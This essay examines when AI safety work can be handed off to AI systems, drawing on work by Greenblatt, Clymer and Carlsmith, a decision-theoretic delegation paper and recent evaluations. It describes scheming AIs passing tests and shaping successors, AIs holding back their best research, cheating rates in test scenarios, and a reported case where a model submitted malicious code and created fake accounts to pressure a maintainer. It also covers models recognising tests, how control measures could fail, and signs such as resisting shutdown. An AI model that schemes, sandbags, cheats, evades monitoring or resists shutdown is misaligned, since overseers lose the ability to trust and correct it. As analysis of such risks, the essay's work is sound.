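A basin also has to be stable in every direction in which an AI might change. Suppose there are a million directions, and each has an independent 99.999% chance of being stable. The chance that all of them are stable is then about 0.005%. One reply is that training and self-modification probably change an AI in relatively few ways. If only a hundred directions matter, the chance rises to 99.9%.

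*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from December 2025, raises a more practical objection. Suppose someone builds a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. She soon finds and fixes the leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. She can prepare it for that only by working out what waves and salt water will do to each part.

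Nobody has a theory that predicts how an AI will change after it has run many research projects, helped to redesign itself and thought hard about what it wants. Suppose it starts with 50 flaws, of which tests can reveal 45, and each round of repairs removes about half of the visible ones. After six rounds, developers will see almost nothing wrong, but all five hidden flaws will remain. The AI may want to help find them, but it too can only guess how it will change.

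The essay says better tools would help, but that the benefit would level off quickly and failure would be nearly certain. This estimate comes from imagining designs that would pass every test and fail later. The essay acknowledges that this exercise may produce too many far-fetched flaws, so the ship is a better argument than the estimate.

### If the first AI is scheming

Greenblatt mostly sets scheming aside, although he considers it a large part of the difficulty. He also sets aside sabotaged training data, attackers who hijack the AI, and an AI that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

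If the first AI is scheming, most of the plan fails. The AI will pass the tests, and developers who keep adjusting it until it scores well may only make it better at hiding its scheming. It will also have a reason to build successors that serve its own goals, so each generation will preserve the original fault. People might recover if the AI were weak enough, but Greenblatt doesn't consider this promising.

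Greenblatt would reduce the risk by handing off to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. Ideally they would be no more intelligent than top human experts, though they might work more than 30 times as fast. Such AIs are less likely to scheme than more capable ones, and easier to control while developers test them. But the job may require them to learn as efficiently as the best people do. If so, they could soon become far more capable than people by training on much more data, and he has no particular solution to this.

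Small risks add up over generations, as they do in a chain of overseers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* models a handoff as a series of agents, each of which helps people estimate the probability that the next one isn't scheming. If that probability is 98% each time, given that the previous agent was sound, the chance that ten generations in a row are sound is about 82%. If people believe the probability is 98% but it is really 90%, the chance is about 35%.

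Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes three ways to get alignment research done despite this danger. The AIs that people need may not scheme, people may detect and prevent scheming, or they may get good research out of AIs that are scheming. Carlsmith finds the last option quite scary because people would have to judge the research entirely on its merits, and the AIs could hold back their best work.

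A reader of *Types of handoff to AIs* thought it could be right to hand off trust despite a serious chance of scheming, if the alternatives were worse. This might be true for a developer whose rival is about to release something more dangerous. But any developer that feels behind can make the same argument, so a developer making it needs evidence about the rival as well as the AI.

### Clymer's two conditions

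In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Clymer asks whether handing safety work to AIs is safer than leaving people in charge, not whether it is safe in absolute terms, since people also make mistakes, leak secrets and approve things they haven't read. The AIs might take on the whole job of building a safe superintelligence, only build a better successor, or advise people on whether to trust them with either task.

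He says the AIs must be more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable at everything the task requires. Developers could test capability by working with the AIs for several months. They could also train an AI on data that leaves out all safety research from 2024, then see whether it rediscovers the results.

Trustworthiness is harder to establish, and Clymer offers four arguments that developers could combine:

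- **Alignment.** The AIs behave safely on similar work and aren't faking it. They then keep testing one another as the work gets harder, at least as well as people would have tested them.
- **Control.** The system would raise an alarm unless several AIs misbehaved at nearly the same time. Clymer compares this to a dictator who stays in power for years because the many people who hate him can't coordinate.
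- **Exhausted research.** AIs working under supervision have already studied whether to hand off, and people who sample their records find that every objection they raise has an answer. More human research would then be unlikely to change the conclusion.
- **Incentives.** The AIs receive rewards for good work and for reporting one another, much as employees do.

The alignment argument holds only if the AIs don't all fail together. If they are copies of one model, a single bad philosophical idea could spread through all of them, whereas a person might have noticed and stopped it. The control argument has the same weakness, because copies may be able to predict when the others will join them in misbehaving. Clymer agrees with a critic that control without people is precarious, and would use it only as a second layer of defence.

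Comparing AIs with people also sets a low standard when the people are rushed. AIs could be safer than an exhausted safety team and still not be safe enough to run the company.

### Does good work on checkable tasks carry over?

Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could trust an AI's arguments. He imagined a foundation that holds an essay contest about its own mistakes and always gives the prize to someone who tells it not to worry. An AI trained on the judges' choices would learn to reassure them.

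Clymer replied that AIs would gain most of their ability from tasks with checkable answers. Developers would then train them to revise their views as reasonable people do, instead of repeating what people currently believe. If such an AI wasn't faking and stayed aligned, its conclusions after long thought should be about as good as those people would have reached.

Clymer's critics doubted that skill at checkable tasks would carry over to judgements nobody can check. One argued that a safe handoff requires people to recognise work that only looks good and to make an AI whose descendants stay aligned. In this critic's view, those two problems are already the core of aligning a superintelligence. If so, a handoff saves less effort than it seems to. Clymer thinks detecting an AI that is faking is easier than coping with a huge change in the AI's circumstances. For example, if an AI planned to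 behave well on six-month tasks and then betray people when asked to build its successor, people might be able to detect that plan.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it, and alignment research includes all three. In some work, people only need to see whether a number improves, such as how often a model cheats. In ordinary science, they also have to interpret experiments, but new data eventually exposes many mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they have to rely mostly on reasoning, and people have a much poorer record of reaching agreement this way.

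He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds. AIs could then do a lot of empirical work on how to judge the third, such as finding out when an AI trained on easy problems also behaves well on hard ones. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train an AI on level one and test it on level two. Success would be some evidence that the AI would also do well on level three, unless it was deliberately misleading them.

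A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* was less hopeful. The commenter pointed out that developers can ultimately measure AI's capabilities by revenue or by how many chips it helps produce, and can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong, and a failure may be permanent. Automating capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier than automating alignment research.

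Carlsmith thinks research can be automated without a full hand-off. AIs could do alignment research at the level of top experts while people continued to evaluate the results and stepped in only when they saw a problem. He uses "hand-off" to mean the later stage, when people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research.

Greenblatt suggests several tests for this stage. Developers could ask AIs to reproduce safety research that nobody has published, or to make progress in a field such as string theory using only old data. They could train an AI under deliberately weak supervision, then use better judges to see whether it had learned to exploit the weakness. They could also hold a long trial. If the AIs will have five months to work after the handoff, a one-month trial at 50 times human speed would cover about four years of human work, though people might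 need years to check it.

*Agenda reflection testing automated alignment* warns that people are already poor at catching errors in model outputs and may become complacent if a handover seems to go well at first.

### The whole job or one task at a time

The owner doesn't have to hand over everything at once. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when someone should delegate to an AI that may differ from her in its beliefs, its values and its *reach*, meaning the decisions it has access to. Suppose first that the owner and the AI have the same values. She should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

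𝔼[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

This means that whenever she learns the AI expects at least a given amount, she must expect at least that amount too. The condition resembles epistemic dominance, except that she defers to the AI instead of to its overseer.

If her values and the AI's may differ, the AI must also prefer one option to another whenever she would do so after learning what the AI believes and wants. Hardly any AI could meet this condition, but a full handoff requires it. Letting AIs take over moral deliberation, as an essay published by Forethought proposes, requires it too, at least if the AIs are to decide every question.

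Handing over one kind of decision is much easier to justify. Suppose someone offers the owner a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she thinks rain has an even chance. Her AI will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%, but it is badly underconfident, because it always rains when the estimate is 60% and never when it is 40%. If the ticket costs 50 cents, she gains nothing on average by deciding herself and 25 cents by letting the AI decide. At any other price, she does at least as well by delegating. They still disagree about what the ticket is worth, because if she knew the AI's estimate was 60%, she would pay 90 cents for it and the AI wouldn't.

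For decisions that haven't come up yet, Herrmann and colleagues use a score:

score = expected losses from mistakes − expected gains from good choices

Lower scores are better, so the owner should delegate if the AI's score on the decisions it would face is no higher than her own score on the decisions she would face.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box, but a random bias makes him too eager or too reluctant to open it. By the paper's calculation, Alice scores −2 if she decides alone and −0.92 if Bob decides. Lower scores are better, so she should keep the decision. These scores overstate the difference because they count a missed gain twice. Alice wins an average of 2 if she decides alone and about 1.92 if Bob decides.

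In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can open five boxes, while she can open only three. Delegating improves her score from −0.11 to −1.57 (lower is better), so she should do it even if he charges a small fee.

Suppose the company's AI would save the owner $300,000 a year by choosing suppliers in her place, but its bias towards suppliers convenient for it would cost her $50,000. She should hand the task over, particularly if she can replace a bad supplier. Ten-year plans are different. Suppose letting the AI approve them would earn her an extra $2 million a year, with a 2% chance each year of losing her $80 million company. The average loss is $1.6 million a year, so on average she still gains. But over ten years she has an 18% chance of losing the company, after which she couldn't take the decision back.

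Herrmann and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work. A handoff is such a sequence, and early decisions in it can take away the owner's control over later ones. She should therefore use the score only where she can undo mistakes, which is the low-stakes condition that debate also relies on.

She also has to keep track of the tasks together, because several handoffs that each look good could combine into something like the debt trap. Greenblatt expects partial handoffs to matter well before full ones. But he thinks people should complete the handoff once AIs are safely in the basin, because human work could soon become too slow to compete.

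### What current models can be trusted with

AIs are already good at alignment research when they can measure the result. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten alignment failures in small open models. These included giving in to a user's false belief, obeying instructions hidden in data, and seeking power without need. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit that used longer conversations. This work is Carlsmith's easiest kind of research, because people had already chosen the failures and how to score them.

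Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave them 92 pairs of safety research proposals and had them choose between the two in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

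Good judgement and good conduct don't necessarily go together. The same GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, it cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If an AI cheated independently in 0.8% of its tasks, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. The owner could accept that risk for work she can redo, but not for deciding which successor to trust.

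An AI may also recognise that an action is harmful and do it anyway. During a test by UK AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and ran without its cybersecurity safeguards. UK AISI reported no resulting harm.

UK AISI replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent. Yet when the researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said the attack would be harmful. An owner who only interviewed this model about its values could easily have approved it.

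Newer Claude models attacked less often, but said more often that someone was testing them. They may have become safer, or better at recognising tests, or both. Greenblatt's plan assumes that developers have already solved this problem.

On this evidence, the owner could let current AIs run supervised experiments whose results are measurable and whose effects are easy to reverse. She shouldn't let them choose the safety plan or decide when they deserve more authority.

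### A checklist for handing off and taking back

The owner should set her limits before she knows the results, because a developer under pressure will be tempted to relax them afterwards. The table below lists conditions for handing over a class of decisions. The first five apply to any handoff, and the last three become essential when she can't easily reverse the handoff.

| Condition for handing off | Test | Position in December 2026 |
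|---|---|---|
| She can undo any mistake the AI might make | Run the company without the AI for a week | Possible now, but a test for options that disappear years later is missing |
| The AI does the work better than the people it replaces | Work trials, and research problems whose answers developers kept out of its training | Tests exist; AIs do well at reducing measurable failures and badly at judging proposals |
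| It doesn't cheat when cheating would pay | Gray Swan's scenarios | Test exists; rates range from 0.8% to 62.8% |
| It avoids actions that it calls harmful | Ask about an action, then give it the opportunity, as UK AISI did | Test exists; Claude Mythos 5 often failed |
| It behaves as well on work people can't check | Train it under weak supervision and grade it with better judges | Possible where better judges exist, missing elsewhere |
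| It isn't scheming | Staged temptations and inspection of its internal computation | Partial tests exist; one that works on an AI able to recognise tests is missing |
| Its successors are at least as corrigible | Repeat these tests on each generation, with judges the AI didn't build | Possible in part; a test of how an AI changes after years of autonomous work is missing |
| On long-run questions, an informed person would follow the global process over the AI | A test of epistemic dominance | Missing |

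Taking decisions back is harder if people have forgotten how to do the work. Greenblatt wants AIs to keep reviewing the handoff and bring people back if that would be better. But he also thinks that if the AIs are better than people at repairing a failing handoff, and nobody can slow development down, it may be safer to let the AIs continue. This makes sense if the AIs are making honest mistakes, but scheming AIs would make the same argument. The owner therefore needs signs of trouble that don't depend on her AI's advice, and to act on them while she still can.

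| Sign that she should take decisions back | How she could notice it | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cheats more often than the limit she set | Regular tests with new scenarios | Cheating by an AI that recognises the tests |
| It hides a mistake or misleads a reviewer | Random audits of its complete records | Deception that the auditors can't understand |
| It delays or resists a shutdown | Unannounced drills in which she really does switch it off | An AI that will resist only when the stakes are higher |
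| Dismissing it would cost more than she can afford | Ask every month whether the company could pay its debts without it, this year and in later years | Costs that nobody thinks to ask about |
| Outside reviewers can't reproduce its conclusions | Give the same evidence to people and to a different company's model | Errors that the reviewers share with the AI |
| People can no longer do the work themselves | Have them do part of it every few months | Skills needed only in an emergency |
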